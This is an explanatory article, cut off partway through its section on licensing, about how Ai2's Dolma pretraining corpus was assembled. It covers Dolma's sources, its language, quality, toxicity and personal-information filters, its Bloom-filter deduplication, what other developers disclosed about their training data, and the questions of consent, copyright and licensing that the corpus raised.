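# How Luca Soldaini and the Dolma team documented their filtering, deduplication and data-risk choices

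## What Dolma is and why its recipe was published

Dolma is a collection of about three trillion tokens of English text for training language models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, released it in August 2023 along with the software its researchers wrote to build it. The name stands for "Data for Open Language Models' Appetite", referring to OLMo, the institute's family of open language models. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) later described in full where the text came from, what they removed at each step, and which experiments guided them.

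In pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, called the pretraining corpus. Later stages tune the model for particular uses, such as answering questions. The pieces of text are called tokens. They are words or parts of words, and a program called a tokenizer splits the text into them. Dolma's 2.3 trillion words make 3.06 trillion tokens when counted with the tokenizer for LLaMA, a model that Meta released in 2023. The number of tokens per word varies with the kind of text. Using a different tokenizer, the team measured 1.15 tokens per word in Reddit posts and 2.45 in computer code, where tabs and line breaks take up tokens of their own.

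Most of Dolma's text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that has gathered more than 250 billion web pages since 2007 and releases them in periodic snapshots. The Dolma team used 25 of the 97 snapshots released by February 2024, from early 2020 to early 2023. Raw web pages are full of menus, boilerplate, repeated articles and non-English text, so anyone who trains on them has to decide what to discard.

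Those decisions matter because a model learns nothing from text that a filter has removed. The tokenizer in the team's experiments has a vocabulary of 50,280 tokens, and 223 of them, mostly odd runs of blank space, never occur in Dolma. Training on Dolma would leave the model's entries for those tokens unchanged. Filtering also limits which languages a model can learn. Some non-English text gets through the filters, but the team expects it to give a model no meaningful ability in any other language. The kinds of writing in a corpus matter too. The team trained six models of the same size on 150 billion tokens each, one on Dolma and the rest on five other open corpora, and measured how well each predicted text from hundreds of sources. The models trained only on web pages did poorly. The model trained on the Pile, an older corpus of many hand-picked sources, did well, though the test favours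 it by drawing on similar sources. The Dolma model nearly matched it.

Dolma began as about 200 terabytes of raw text and ended as 11. The team kept roughly 6 percent, in other words, and most of the choices that shaped the corpus were choices to remove something. What remained, in the version that the paper describes (1.6), came from six kinds of source:

| Source | Kind of text | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) |
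|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | web pages | 3,734 | 2,479 |
| GitHub | computer code | 210 | 411 |
| Reddit | social media | 377 | 89 |
| Semantic Scholar | academic papers | 38.8 | 70 |
| Project Gutenberg | public-domain books | 0.056 | 6.0 |
| Wikipedia, Wikibooks | encyclopedic | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Total | | 4,367 | 3,059 |

Web text is about 81 percent of the corpus, and books and encyclopedias together are about a third of one percent. Elsewhere, the paper gives the web portion as 2.28 trillion tokens instead of 2.48 trillion. An earlier version of the paper, *Dolma* (2024), accounts for the difference by separately listing 198 billion tokens from C4, an older corpus that other researchers had built by filtering Common Crawl. The contents also changed between releases. In *Dolma*, the datasheet for the first release in August 2023, Soldaini, Bhagia and colleagues counted 5.2 billion documents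 and no Reddit posts.

### The case for publication

Ai2's researchers had hoped to train their language model on someone else's data. Soldaini, Kyle Lo and Dirk Groeneveld described the project's origins on Interconnects, a podcast hosted by their Ai2 colleague Nathan Lambert. (The transcript was produced by software, and the page warns that it attributes speakers poorly, so it is uncertain who made any single remark.) Some 40 or 50 people at the institute met in February 2023 to plan the model, for which they wanted two trillion tokens. Falcon, another group's corpus, came out that year, but its public part was too small. One speaker recalled that there were no open pretraining datasets at the time, but the Dolma paper describes several. C4, at 175 billion tokens, and the Pile, at 387 billion, were too small, and the bigger corpora that followed had other drawbacks. Falcon and the second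 version of RedPajama contained only web pages. The first RedPajama, at 1.2 trillion tokens, came closest and served as an inspiration, though other researchers had found quality problems in it.

The Dolma team's first argument for publishing its corpus is that it helps people who use language models or build products on them. Earlier studies had found that models do better on tasks that resemble their pretraining data, and that social biases in the data can call for extra care when using a model. People who know what a model was trained on can therefore make a better guess at where it will fail.

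Some research on language models requires the training text itself, not only a good description of it. To find out whether a model has memorised a passage, a researcher has to search the corpus for it and count how often it occurs. To find out whether a high test score reflects ability or recall, the researcher has to check whether the test questions were in the training text. Tracing a model's output back to the documents behind it also requires those documents. The Dolma team lists all three as research that depends on open data.

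Ai2 also released the Dolma Toolkit, the software that filters and mixes the text, so that others could repeat the process, change one step and see the effect.

The claim about research seems to me the hardest to dispute, since a search requires something to search.

The studies the team cites link performance to the data, but the claim about users also assumes that they consult such documentation and choose better because of it. The paper offers no evidence for either assumption.

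Soldaini's statements emphasize the benefits of openness for research. In *OLMo & Friends*, a talk at a workshop of the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, he argued that laboratories share few details of how they develop models "even when the resulting models are openly distributed", which makes the models hard to study and slows the field. In the podcast, a remark under his name says that OLMo was originally meant to help others do research, which meant releasing every component. In his blog post for the 2023 release, as quoted in the news article *Allen Institute for AI Releases Largest Open Text Dataset Ever*, he called the recipe's approach the most appropriate for a first attempt but added that this "doesn't mean it's the best or only way".

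Openness also has drawbacks, which the team acknowledged. When Lambert asked whether a laboratory that kept its data private could make faster progress, the answer attributed to Lo was an emphatic yes. According to a remark credited to Soldaini, people regularly offered to sell Ai2 data but lost interest when they heard the institute wanted to release it. Documentation also takes labour. Soldaini is credited with saying, of trained models, that simply opening up the institute's storage would be "utterly useless" unless the people who did the work wrote down what they knew. The same reasoning applies to a corpus and is a fair reason to publish a recipe alongside the data.

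### What other developers disclosed

The Dolma team reviewed the published documents for six well-known models and recorded what each developer had reported about its pretraining data, to show how little information outsiders had. The results describe the situation in 2023 and early 2024.

| Model (developer) | Size and sources | Filtering and deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 (Google) | Larger than its predecessor's corpus; broad kinds of text only | Quality filtering, deduplication and removal of personal information reported, without details |
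| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | No size; internet text and data from third parties | Removal of text that broke usage policies; nothing on quality or duplicates |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Next to nothing | Next to nothing |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 2 trillion tokens; no Meta user data | Some sites with much personal information excluded, without naming them; nothing on quality |
| LLaMA (Meta) | 1.4 trillion tokens; named sources with the share of each | Tools named, but no threshold for the quality filter; nothing on personal information |
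| OPT (Meta) | 180 billion tokens; named sources | Deduplication method and threshold given; nothing on quality, toxicity or personal information |

Within a single year, Meta became less open about its training data. It named every source for LLaMA, down to the 4.5 percent that came from Wikipedia, but gave little more than a total for Llama 2, although it released both models. Even LLaMA's account would not let anyone rebuild the corpus, because it describes a quality filter without giving the threshold, so readers can't tell how much text the filter removed.

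Disclosure by the large companies has not improved since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the topics on which companies were most opaque. Meta's score halved, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which outsiders could check for themselves if the data were open. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers assessed a different set of companies, replaced many indicators and set stricter standards for several, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes. But some of the decline is real, because Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they previously shared.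 There were exceptions, above all IBM, which scored 95.

A company can also count as open about its data without publishing what a particular reader needs. In his July 2026 guide *How to assess openness of training data*, Blankvoort distinguishes four things a developer might publish. A list of sources mainly helps people who want to check rights. The exact mixture helps with theoretical evaluation, the filtering method with replication, and the full dataset with open-source development. Ai2 published all four for Dolma, though Blankvoort writes that developers rarely do.

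### Four design goals

The team wanted Dolma to resemble the corpora used to train existing models, to be large enough to train large models, and to be suitable for public release. Where there was no agreed practice, they wanted to base their decisions on evidence. These aims sometimes conflict, and much of the recipe can only be understood as a compromise between them.

The team prioritized resemblance to other training corpora because Dolma was meant for studying models in general, including those "developed behind closed doors". If Dolma follows the usual recipe, a finding about it has some chance of holding for those models too. The team therefore used familiar sources and kept to English, where earlier practice was best known. The researchers acknowledged that keeping to English reinforces the habit of treating it as the default language. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) mentions outside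 researchers who used Dolma to predict what closed models might have trained on. But the team could copy only what other developers had disclosed, which was almost nothing for several of the models in the table above. How far results carry over to those models is therefore conjecture.

Known recipes also had gaps and sometimes disagreed. In those cases the team ran data ablations, training otherwise identical models with and without one curation choice, and preferred whichever option scored better across a range of tests. These models had about 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the 7 to 70 billion common at the time. The team acknowledged that some choices might not hold for larger models.

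The team based its target of two to three trillion tokens on research into how models improve with scale. Hoffmann and colleagues suggested in 2022 that, to make the best use of computing power, the amount of training text should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Later models such as Llama 2 kept improving when their developers trained them on more text than this proportion called for. Ai2 planned for models of up to 70 billion parameters, according to the first datasheet by Soldaini and colleagues, and three trillion tokens would give a model of that size about 43 tokens per parameter. The team downloaded only as much of Common Crawl as it thought it needed, assuming that cleaning would shrink the text at least tenfold. This limited how strict the filters could be later.

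The Dolma team took openness to mean sharing the data and documenting how it was made, and they departed from known recipes where these conflicted with that goal. They left out Books3, a collection of books at the centre of copyright lawsuits, although LLaMA had used it. They also filtered out personal information, a step that earlier recipes hardly discussed. These departures made Dolma safer to release but slightly less similar to the corpora it was supposed to resemble.

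### Soldaini's part

The paper has 36 authors, and an appendix lists who did what. Soldaini and Lo led the project together and took part in every aspect, from planning to discussions with lawyers. Soldaini developed the language filter. He worked on the quality filter with Rodney Kinney and Zejiang Shen, on the filter for personal information with Lo and Abhilasha Ravichander, and on the design and code of the toolkit with Kinney and Lo. Khyathi Chandu and Aakanksha Naik developed the toxicity filter, and Groeneveld wrote the Bloom filter that finds duplicates. A group that included Ai2's David Atkinson, Jesse Dodge, Jennifer Dumas and Crystal Nam led the work on licensing and release policy.

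By 2026 Soldaini had left Ai2 for Microsoft. GeekWire reported that at least ten former Ai2 staff had made the same move, including Lo and Groeneveld, and that the researchers had joined Mustafa Suleyman's Superintelligence team, which builds Microsoft's own advanced models. Ai2 said it remained committed to fully open AI, though its board chair, Bill Hilf, had called the cost of open research at the largest scale "extraordinary". Soldaini's statements above in favour of open data all date from his time at Ai2.

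## Choosing the text: language, quality and duplicates

A web page went through seven steps before entering Dolma. The Ai2 team first ran an existing program called CCNet, which deletes very common paragraphs and sorts pages by language. The team used its own pipeline for everything after that.

| Step, in order | What it removes | Amount removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CCNet: common paragraphs | Paragraphs repeated within a batch of files | About 70% of paragraphs |
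| 2. CCNet: language | Pages scoring below 0.5 for English | 61.7% of bytes |
| 3. Addresses | Repeat copies of the same URL | 53.2% of documents |
| 4. Whole pages | Pages with identical text | 14.9% of documents left after step 3 |
| 5. Quality rules | Pages that look unlike prose | 22.7% of characters (C4 rule), 15.2% (Gopher rules) |
| 6. Content filters | Toxic sentences, personal information | Varies with the threshold |
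| 7. Paragraphs | Remaining repeated paragraphs | 18.7% of paragraphs |

### The toolkit

The Dolma Toolkit reduces most of this work to two operations, filtering and mixing. To set up a filter, a user chooses a unit of text (such as a document, paragraph or sentence), a scoring method (such as a classifier or a simple pattern search) and a removal policy (deleting the flagged text or replacing it with a placeholder). Dolma's language filter, for example, scores whole documents with a classifier and deletes those with low scores.

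In *Data to feed OLMo's Appetite*, the page for an early release of the software, Soldaini, Lo and colleagues listed three commands: tag, dedupe and mix. The tag command writes its results to separate files without changing the text, so a researcher can try a new threshold without scoring every page again. Mixing combines many files into fewer. At this stage a user can give a source more weight by reading its files twice, drop duplicates, or remove test questions that have leaked into the training text. Ai2 also included ready-made versions of the rules behind several well-known corpora.

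In an internal test, the toolkit needed 122 processor hours per terabyte. At that rate, Dolma's 200 terabytes of raw text would take 24,400 processor hours, or a little over five days on one rented machine with 192 virtual processors, which agrees with the team's estimate. The test reproduced C4's filters rather than Dolma's full pipeline, and the estimate leaves out CCNet. CCNet's developers reported in 2019 that a single snapshot took about nine hours on 5,000 processor cores. That is about 45,000 processor hours, nearly twice the toolkit estimate for the whole corpus.

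### Language

Facebook's AI researchers developed CCNet, and other developers had already used it to prepare the data for LLaMA and RedPajama. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) explained in *CCNet* why the pipeline deletes repeated paragraphs before identifying a page's language. Non-English pages often carry English cookie warnings and menus, which can mislead a language classifier. Removing these first made classification more reliable, especially for less common languages.

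To find repeats, CCNet lowercases each paragraph, replaces the digits, and strips punctuation and accents. It then computes a hash, a short number derived from the text, and compares hashes. Comparing a whole snapshot at once would take a lot of memory, so CCNet works in batches, which the Dolma team capped at 20 gigabytes. If a paragraph appears once in each of two batches, both copies therefore stay in the data.

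The language classifier, FastText, uses short runs of characters to score each page between 0 and 1 for each of 176 languages. The Dolma team kept every page that scored at least 0.5 for English.

Overall, CCNet cut the Common Crawl text from 175.1 terabytes to 27.7, or by 84.2 percent. That total can't be calculated from the table's two separate figures, because one is measured in paragraphs and the other in bytes. Multiplying the shares that survived, 30 percent of paragraphs and 38.3 percent of bytes, would leave only 20 terabytes. More text survived than that because most of the deleted paragraphs were headers and navigation elements, which tend to be short. Measured in bytes, the paragraph step must have removed about 59 percent.

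A language filter can also discard English that differs from its training data. To check for this, the Dolma team ran the classifier on the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing from nine places, including India, Jamaica, the Philippines and Singapore. Every document is in English, so any score below 0.5 would be an error. The team found none, and most documents would have passed even at a threshold of 0.9.

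This is good evidence that the filter does not reject national varieties of English as such. But local experts curated that corpus, and it is much tidier than the web. The audit also couldn't measure how often the filter lets other languages in. When the team examined the finished Dolma corpus with another tool, it could not identify the language of 0.86 percent of documents, and it classified 0.06 percent as Chinese.

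The language of ordinary web pages is harder to identify. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) gathered "about" pages from 10.3 million websites, used them to work out where each site came from, and scored another page from the same site with four language classifiers. All four, including FastText, gave pages from Asia lower English scores than pages from other regions, even after the researchers accounted for topic and length. The classifiers sometimes mistook English text full of product, personal or place names for another language. Other pages did mix languages, for instance by giving the same text in English and Chinese.

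The study included only pages that FastText had already scored above 0.5, so it can't be used to measure how many Asian pages Dolma lost. It does show which pages scored closest to the threshold, and many similar pages probably fell below it.

### Quality rules

Many English pages are still poor material for a language model because they contain keyword lists, menu fragments or strings of random characters. The team screened for these with fixed rules, and a page fails if it breaks any one of them. Most of the rules were devised for Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021, but the last one in the table below comes from C4.

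| Feature | The page fails if |
|---|---|
| Length | it has fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words |
| Median word length | it is under 3 or over 10 characters |
| Symbols | there is more than one for every ten words |
| Words containing a letter | they make up less than 80% of words |
| "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have", "with" | fewer than two of these appear |
| Lines starting with a bullet point | they exceed 90% of lines |
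| Lines ending in an ellipsis | they exceed 30% of lines |
| Repeated lines | they exceed 30% of lines or of characters |
| The commonest short phrase | it fills over 20% of characters (two words), 18% (three) or 16% (four) |
| Repeated longer phrases | they fill over 15% of characters (five words), falling by a point per extra word to 10% (ten) |
| End punctuation (C4) | over half the lines do not end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or quotation mark |

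Several of the rules concern repetition. Gopher's developers wrote in *Scaling Language Models* (2021) that models tend to repeat themselves when they generate text, and that repetitive training data may be part of the cause. The Dolma team added a rule against any token or sequence of tokens that recurs more than 100 times, but it caught only 0.003 percent of characters.

A page about mending a bicycle tyre might have 240 words on 12 lines: a title, four bullet points listing tools, and seven paragraphs of instructions. It is long enough, nearly all its words contain letters, and it uses most of the eight common words. The phrase "the inner tube" appears six times but makes up only about 6 percent of the characters. A third of the lines start with bullets, well within the limit. The title and the four tools have no end punctuation, but they are only 42 percent of the lines, so the page passes.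 If the writer had listed eight tools, nine of 16 lines would lack end punctuation. Because that is more than half, the filter would remove the whole page, including the instructions.

That result follows from the rule as the 2024 datasheet states it, but elsewhere in the same paper the team describes the C4 rule as removing individual paragraphs. In the datasheet for the first release, also titled *Dolma*, both the C4 and Gopher rules remove single lines, so the bicycle page would lose its title and tool list but keep its instructions. Both datasheets give the same percentages, 22.73 and 15.23, which suggests that the wording changed but the measurement did not. Anyone trying to reproduce the corpus would have to check the code to see which rule was applied.

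### How the team tested the rules

The team chose this combination through data ablations, which compared small models trained on text filtered in different ways with one trained on unfiltered text. Training the models to completion would have cost too much, so the team stopped each run at 150 billion tokens.

The team then tested the models on eight established benchmarks covering school science, everyday physical reasoning, reading comprehension and the meaning of pronouns. It chose benchmarks whose questions did not appear in Dolma. The prompts included no worked examples, and the evaluation software ranked the possible answers to each question. The team also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

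C4's punctuation rule alone did better than either the full set of C4 rules or the full set of Gopher rules. Combining it with the Gopher rules gave the best result. So the team had good reason for its choice, at least for small models and this kind of test. A page of poetry fails the punctuation rule because few of its lines end in a full stop, but a model trained without such pages would probably score no worse on a school science test.

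Later work has mostly supported the Gopher rules. *RedPajama* (2024) found that they generally improved test scores, and that the rules about ordinary features of language helped more than the ones about repetition. But the model trained on unfiltered text had the lowest perplexity on Paloma, the broad collection of sources that the Dolma team also used. Filtering can apparently help a model answer questions while making it worse at predicting varied text.

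The thresholds may also be too strict for technical writing. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a newer pipeline, reported that Gopher's limits suit general web text but removed too many specialised and scientific pages. Its developers dropped five conventional rules and reset the thresholds of three more. Removal rates also vary by subject outside science. When Lucy and colleagues applied the Gopher rules to their own sample, they lost 19 percent of pages from legal sites and 47 percent from women's fashion sites. Pages from the subjects with the highest losses often listed products and had probably relied on pictures.

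### Why not let a model judge?

Another way to filter is to train a model on writing that someone considers good and score pages by their resemblance to it. CCNet already provides such a score, based on Wikipedia. The Dolma team chose not to filter this way, citing arguments by the developers of Gopher and Falcon, although many later developers do.

People who use model-based filters may mistake resemblance to a chosen source for quality. Lucy and colleagues found that filters trained on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia favoured news sites, while a filter trained on Wikipedia itself favoured universities and film. They also found that model-based filters were slightly more likely to remove pages by people in less prestigious occupations. Fixed rules also favour some pages over others, as the fashion sites show, but a reader can see what they penalise.

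Wenzek and colleagues found some contrary evidence when they trained numerical representations of English words on three portions of their data. Those trained on the portion most like Wikipedia scored 77.9 on a test of analogies, compared with 62.0 for those trained on the portion least like it. They still kept all three portions, because good text from specialised forums could rate poorly on similarity to Wikipedia for using unfamiliar vocabulary.

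CCNet's scores put 21.9 percent of Dolma's web text in the most Wikipedia-like group, 28.5 percent in the middle and 49.6 percent in the lowest. The team was surprised to find that the quality rules left those proportions unchanged, which means the rules measure something other than likeness to Wikipedia.

In a footnote to *Dolma*, the researchers warned that readers might take "quality" to describe how informative or comprehensive a text is, when quality filters select text by "criteria that are inherently ideological". They kept the word because it is the standard term in the field.

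### Duplicates

Repeated text wastes training time and makes models more likely to memorise it. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* reported that one 61-word sentence occurred more than 60,000 times in C4. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy.

Of every 1,000 pages that come out of CCNet, the team first removes 532 because their address has come up before, which happens whenever Common Crawl visits a page for more than one snapshot. It then removes pages with exactly the same text at different addresses, such as a news story that several papers have published. Empty pages count as duplicates too. This second step removes 14.9 percent of the remaining 468 pages, leaving about 398.

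The last stage removes repeated paragraphs, such as the author bio under every article by the same person. Subtracting the 18.7 percent from the 398 pages would be wrong because this stage mostly shortens pages, and the team measured its share on the text of the 468 pages, before whole-page deduplication.

Checking addresses takes little computation, and removing whole pages early leaves far less text for the slower filters to process. Paragraphs come last because a page with missing paragraphs is harder to judge. If the bicycle page had already lost two paragraphs of instructions, five of its remaining ten lines would lack end punctuation, and losing one more paragraph would make it fail. But the team could only partly follow this principle, because CCNet had already deleted most paragraphs before any quality rule ran.

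Deduplication can't replace the quality rules. Strings of random characters rarely repeat, so they pass every check for duplicates, but the Gopher rules catch many of them.

### The Bloom filter

At each of the three stages, the software has to check billions of times whether it has met an item before. Storing every item would take too much memory, and even storing hashes takes a lot. Wenzek and colleagues needed 40 gigabytes of memory for 1.5 billion hashes. A Bloom filter using ten bits per item would hold the same number in less than two gigabytes.

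The filter is a row of *m* bits that all start at 0. For each item, *k* different hash functions each pick one position in the row. If any of those bits is still 0, the item must be new, so the software keeps it and sets all *k* bits to 1. If they are all 1, the software treats the item as a repeat and deletes it. The filter never misses a real repeat, because the first copy already set the same bits. However, the software sometimes wrongly deletes a new item because earlier items happened to set all of its bits.

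The size of this risk is easy to estimate. After *n* items, the chance that any given bit is still 0 is about e^(−kn/m). A false match requires all *k* bits to be 1, so its probability is about:

(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With ten bits per item and seven hash functions, the fraction of bits still 0 when the filter is full is e^(−0.7), or about 0.497. The other 0.503 are 1, so the chance that all seven bits checked for a new item are already 1 is 0.503^7, or about 0.008. The filter would therefore mistake about eight in every 1,000 new items for duplicates and remove them. Each mistake removes an original page in the whole-page stage, or an original paragraph, possibly from the middle of an argument, in the paragraph stage.

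By the same formula, if twice as many items arrive as planned, leaving only five bits for each, the error rate rises from 0.8 percent to about 14 percent. Users can't enlarge the filter halfway through, so the instructions for *The big friendly filter*, Ai2's separate Bloom filter program, advise them to "guess high" when estimating the number of items.

Exact matching also misses near-duplicates. At the whole-page stage, changing a single character, even a space or a punctuation mark, gives a page a different hash, so two copies of an article that differ only in the date at the top both pass. The paragraph stage should then delete most of the second copy, leaving a stub, but it can't help if someone has lightly edited every paragraph. Methods that look for similar documents would catch such cases, but *LSHBloom* (2024), which proposes a more efficient alternative, describes existing approaches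 as often extremely demanding in both time and memory.

### Code and Reddit posts

The team took Dolma's code from the Stack, a collection of GitHub files from which other researchers had already removed near-duplicates. Rules for prose make little sense for code, so the team used different ones. It left out data formats such as JSON and CSV, stripped copyright notices from the tops of files, and removed files with any line over 1,000 characters or an average line length over 100. Rules of this kind, taken from RedPajama, marked 41.5 percent of the code for removal. The team added others from StarCoder, a model for programming, including one that removed Java, JavaScript and Python files with almost no comments or almost nothing but comments. In ablations, the two sets together worked better than RedPajama's alone.

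For Reddit, the team tried treating whole threads, partial threads and single posts as documents. Single posts gave the best test results, perhaps because joining posts into a conversation adds artificial formatting. The team then dropped comments with fewer than three net upvotes or under 500 characters. For posts that open a thread, the minimum length is 400 characters in the paper's main text and 500 in its datasheet. The main text also describes removing only whole repeated posts, because posts are short, while the datasheet describes removing repeated paragraphs.

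## Reducing harm: toxic text, personal information and legal risk

A web page can pass every rule for language, quality and duplication and still contain abuse, someone's phone number or a chapter of a recent novel. The Dolma team wrote filters for abuse and contact details. It had no filter for copyright, so it relied on its choice of sources, legal advice and a form for removal requests.

### Toxic text

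Developers filter abusive text in the hope that their models will produce less of it. Khyathi Chandu and Aakanksha Naik, who built Dolma's toxicity filter, trained it on the Jigsaw Toxic Comments dataset, a 2017 collection of forum comments. Each comment carries any number of six labels (toxic, severe toxic, threat, insult, obscene and identity hate) or none at all. Chandu and Naik used the comments to train two classifiers with FastText, the software that also scores pages for English. One looks for "hate" and the other for "NSFW" (not safe for work) text. They differ in which comments served as examples of text to catch:

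| Labels on the comment | "Hate" classifier | "NSFW" classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | leave | leave |
| Obscene only | leave | catch |
| Obscene and at least one other | catch | catch |
| Others, but not obscene | catch | leave |

The team trained the NSFW classifier on obscene abuse. They note that it targets toxic remarks about sexual or obscene subjects, not sexual content in general.

The software splits each web page into sentences, scores them with both classifiers and deletes any sentence above the threshold. One insult in a thread about gardening would disappear, while the advice around it stayed. (In another part of the datasheet, the team writes that it removed whole documents containing toxic sentences, which doesn't match this account.)

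Most sentences scored close to 0 or close to 1. The team tried two thresholds and trained a small model on the text left by each. A threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5 and 7.3 percent of the content. A threshold of 0.0004, which catches even slightly suspect text, removed between 29.1 and 34.9 percent, and the model trained on what remained generally did better on tests. The team still chose 0.4 because it worried about having too little text.

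The shortage came as a surprise. The team had expected its filters to mark much of the same text, but they mostly marked different text, so their losses added up. The punctuation rule marked 22.7 percent of characters, the Gopher rules 15.2 percent and paragraph deduplication 19.1 percent. If these three and the toxicity filter had all marked the same passages, the total loss would have been 22.7 percent. If each marked text independently of the others, the share left at the 0.4 threshold would be about:

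0.773 × 0.848 × 0.809 × 0.927 = 0.49

The stricter threshold for toxic text would remove about a third of the data. The team compared the filters on a sample of 87 million documents and found them nearly independent. One exception was that pages with personal information were slightly more likely to contain hate speech, probably because people direct hate speech at other people.

The team may not have had to choose 0.4. Judging by the removal rates in the experiment, the stricter threshold would have removed another 25 to 30 percent of Dolma's web text. That would have left about 2.3 or 2.4 trillion tokens in total, still within the target of two to three trillion. The team could also have downloaded more of Common Crawl, and it said future versions would do so and use stricter thresholds.

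The published experiment shows that the team could have made better web text for Dolma by the team's own measure. Both classifiers come with the toolkit, so anyone can apply the stricter threshold to the released corpus. Applying a looser one is harder, because restoring deleted sentences means starting again from Common Crawl.

The experiment doesn't show whether the filter makes models write less abuse, which was its purpose, because the benchmarks don't measure this. The amount of text removed is also uncertain, since both datasheets give the share removed at the 0.4 threshold as 1.01 percent, far below the figure in the paper's main text.

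The team also excluded 26,123 Reddit forums that appeared on one of several lists of banned or explicit forums or had an NSFW tag on more than a tenth of their posts. It dropped posts that moderators had removed or that their authors had deleted or marked as adult.

### Does the filter penalise some kinds of English?

Earlier studies had found that toxicity classifiers can discriminate against minority groups. Sachin Kumar and Jacob Morrison, working with Kyle Lo, checked Dolma's classifier on Reddit forums that were devoted to particular countries and had more than 50,000 comments. At every threshold they tested, the share of comments marked as toxic differed by less than five percentage points between any two countries. The team concluded that there was little or no bias.

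That conclusion depends on the assumptions that most people commenting in a country's forum live there and write its variety of English, and that the real share of toxic comments is about the same everywhere.

Suppose that 10 percent of comments in one forum are abusive and the classifier marks exactly those. In a second forum, it marks the 6 percent that are abusive and another 4 percent that are harmless local slang. The audit would find no difference because both rates are 10 percent, even though the classifier treats the second forum unfairly. A difference in rates wouldn't prove bias either, because one forum may have more abuse. Users of different national forums argue about different things under different moderators, so there is little reason to expect equal toxicity.

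A gap of five percentage points can also be large. If the classifier marked 3 percent of comments in one forum and 8 percent in another, the second would lose more than twice the share of its comments, yet the pair would pass.

A better audit would have people label a sample of comments from each place, count the classifier's mistakes, and also check for differences within countries. The team already had tweets labelled as African American or white-aligned English, which it used to test how well models predict text. The same tweets could have shown whether the classifier scores the two groups differently.

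### Personal information

Language models sometimes repeat personal details from their training text. Programs such as Microsoft's Presidio use a trained model to find such details, but running one over a corpus of Dolma's size would have been impractical. The team instead used regular expressions, which are search patterns that describe the shape of a piece of text, such as characters on either side of an @ sign. They are much faster but less accurate. The team searched only for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet), because patterns can find these with few false alarms.

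If a page has five or fewer matches, the software replaces each with a placeholder and keeps the page. For example, it would replace the secretary's email address and phone number on a village choir's page. The software deletes any page with more than five matches, such as a school's staff page with 14 teachers' email addresses. The team reasoned that pages with many contact details are more likely to expose other personal information.

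Masking affected 0.02 percent of web documents, and deletion affected 0.001 percent. In ablations, masking the matches rather than deleting them made no difference to the models, as one would expect with so little text involved. Both datasheets give higher figures, 0.05 percent for masking and 0.11 percent for deletion. Different units might explain part of the gap, but the datasheets' figure for deletion is about a hundred times larger.

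One in 5,000 also seems low, given how many websites print a contact number. CCNet may have already removed many of these numbers when it removed repeated footers. The patterns may also miss many of them.

The datasheet in *Dolma* includes the patterns, apparently with the labels for phone numbers and IP addresses swapped. As printed, the phone pattern matches ten digits in groups of three, three and four. It would catch (206) 555-0143 but not 206 555 0143, because it allows no space before the last group. It would miss many European numbers as usually written and wrongly match some ten-digit ISBNs. The email pattern would miss "anna at example dot org". The team refers readers to its code for the exact versions, which may behave differently.

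Even improved, these patterns would miss most other personal information. For example, they would find nothing to match in a sentence giving a woman's full name, home address and diagnosis. The team acknowledged that Dolma might contain sensitive personal or financial details. When describing the filter, it reported how much the patterns caught but not how much they missed, so readers cannot tell from the paper what share of contact details remains.

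Reddit posts are short, so the team dropped any post with a match, according to the main text, although the datasheet describes masking there as well. For code, the team applied the web rule and also ran detect-secrets, a Yelp program that looks for things like passwords and access keys, and removed every file in which it found one.

The team also argued that all of the text was already publicly available. This is true, but if a page's author later edits or deletes the page, the copies of Dolma that people have downloaded will not change.

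### Consent, Books3 and Reddit

Ai2 consulted legal and ethics experts early in the project. A committee with members from inside and outside the institute reviewed the plans, and the team adopted its recommendations, which the datasheet doesn't list.

The team did not ask the people whose writing is in Dolma for consent, and said this followed the practice of similar projects. It had considered arrangements that allow consent, such as licensing text from its owners or having a trust manage it for them. But no leading model had been trained on data gathered in these ways, so such a corpus would not have resembled the ones the team wanted to study.

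People can fill in a form to have text by or about them removed from Dolma, but they must first know or suspect that it is there. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) was based on a meeting of 30 researchers and practitioners. Baack and colleagues recommended this kind of removal route, along with an easy way for non-specialists to check whether a dataset contains their data. They also noted that if a dataset's contents keep changing, researchers can no longer be sure that they are working with identical data. The Dolma team wrote that it would compromise on reproducibility in cases of significant harm.

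The team avoided one obvious legal risk by leaving out Books3. The books in Dolma are mostly in the public domain, which at the time meant published before 1927, so the book collection adds few modern books to a model's training data. Passages from copyrighted books can still enter Dolma through web pages that reproduce them.

Reddit was a harder case. The team used about 378 million posts that the Pushshift project had collected through Reddit's public interface. They relied on the terms in force in March 2023 and did not contact the people who wrote the posts. Reddit later changed its terms and Pushshift stopped distributing the data, so anyone repeating this step now has to find an unofficial copy.

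### The change of licence

Ai2 first released Dolma in August 2023 under its own ImpACT licence, which was stricter than the corpus's present licence. ImpACT sets conditions according to how risky Ai2 considers a release, and Ai2 classed Dolma as medium risk. According to the first datasheet, *Dolma*, users could not redistribute the corpus unchanged. They could publish derivatives if they passed on the limits on use and filed a public report on each derivative's impact.

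These terms were hard to reconcile with those of some sources. In *Compatibility of ImpACT MR license with wikipedia, project gutenberg etc*, a post on Dolma's download page, hac541309 asked whether Ai2 could redistribute Wikipedia under ImpACT, since Wikipedia's own licences require people to share copies on the same terms.

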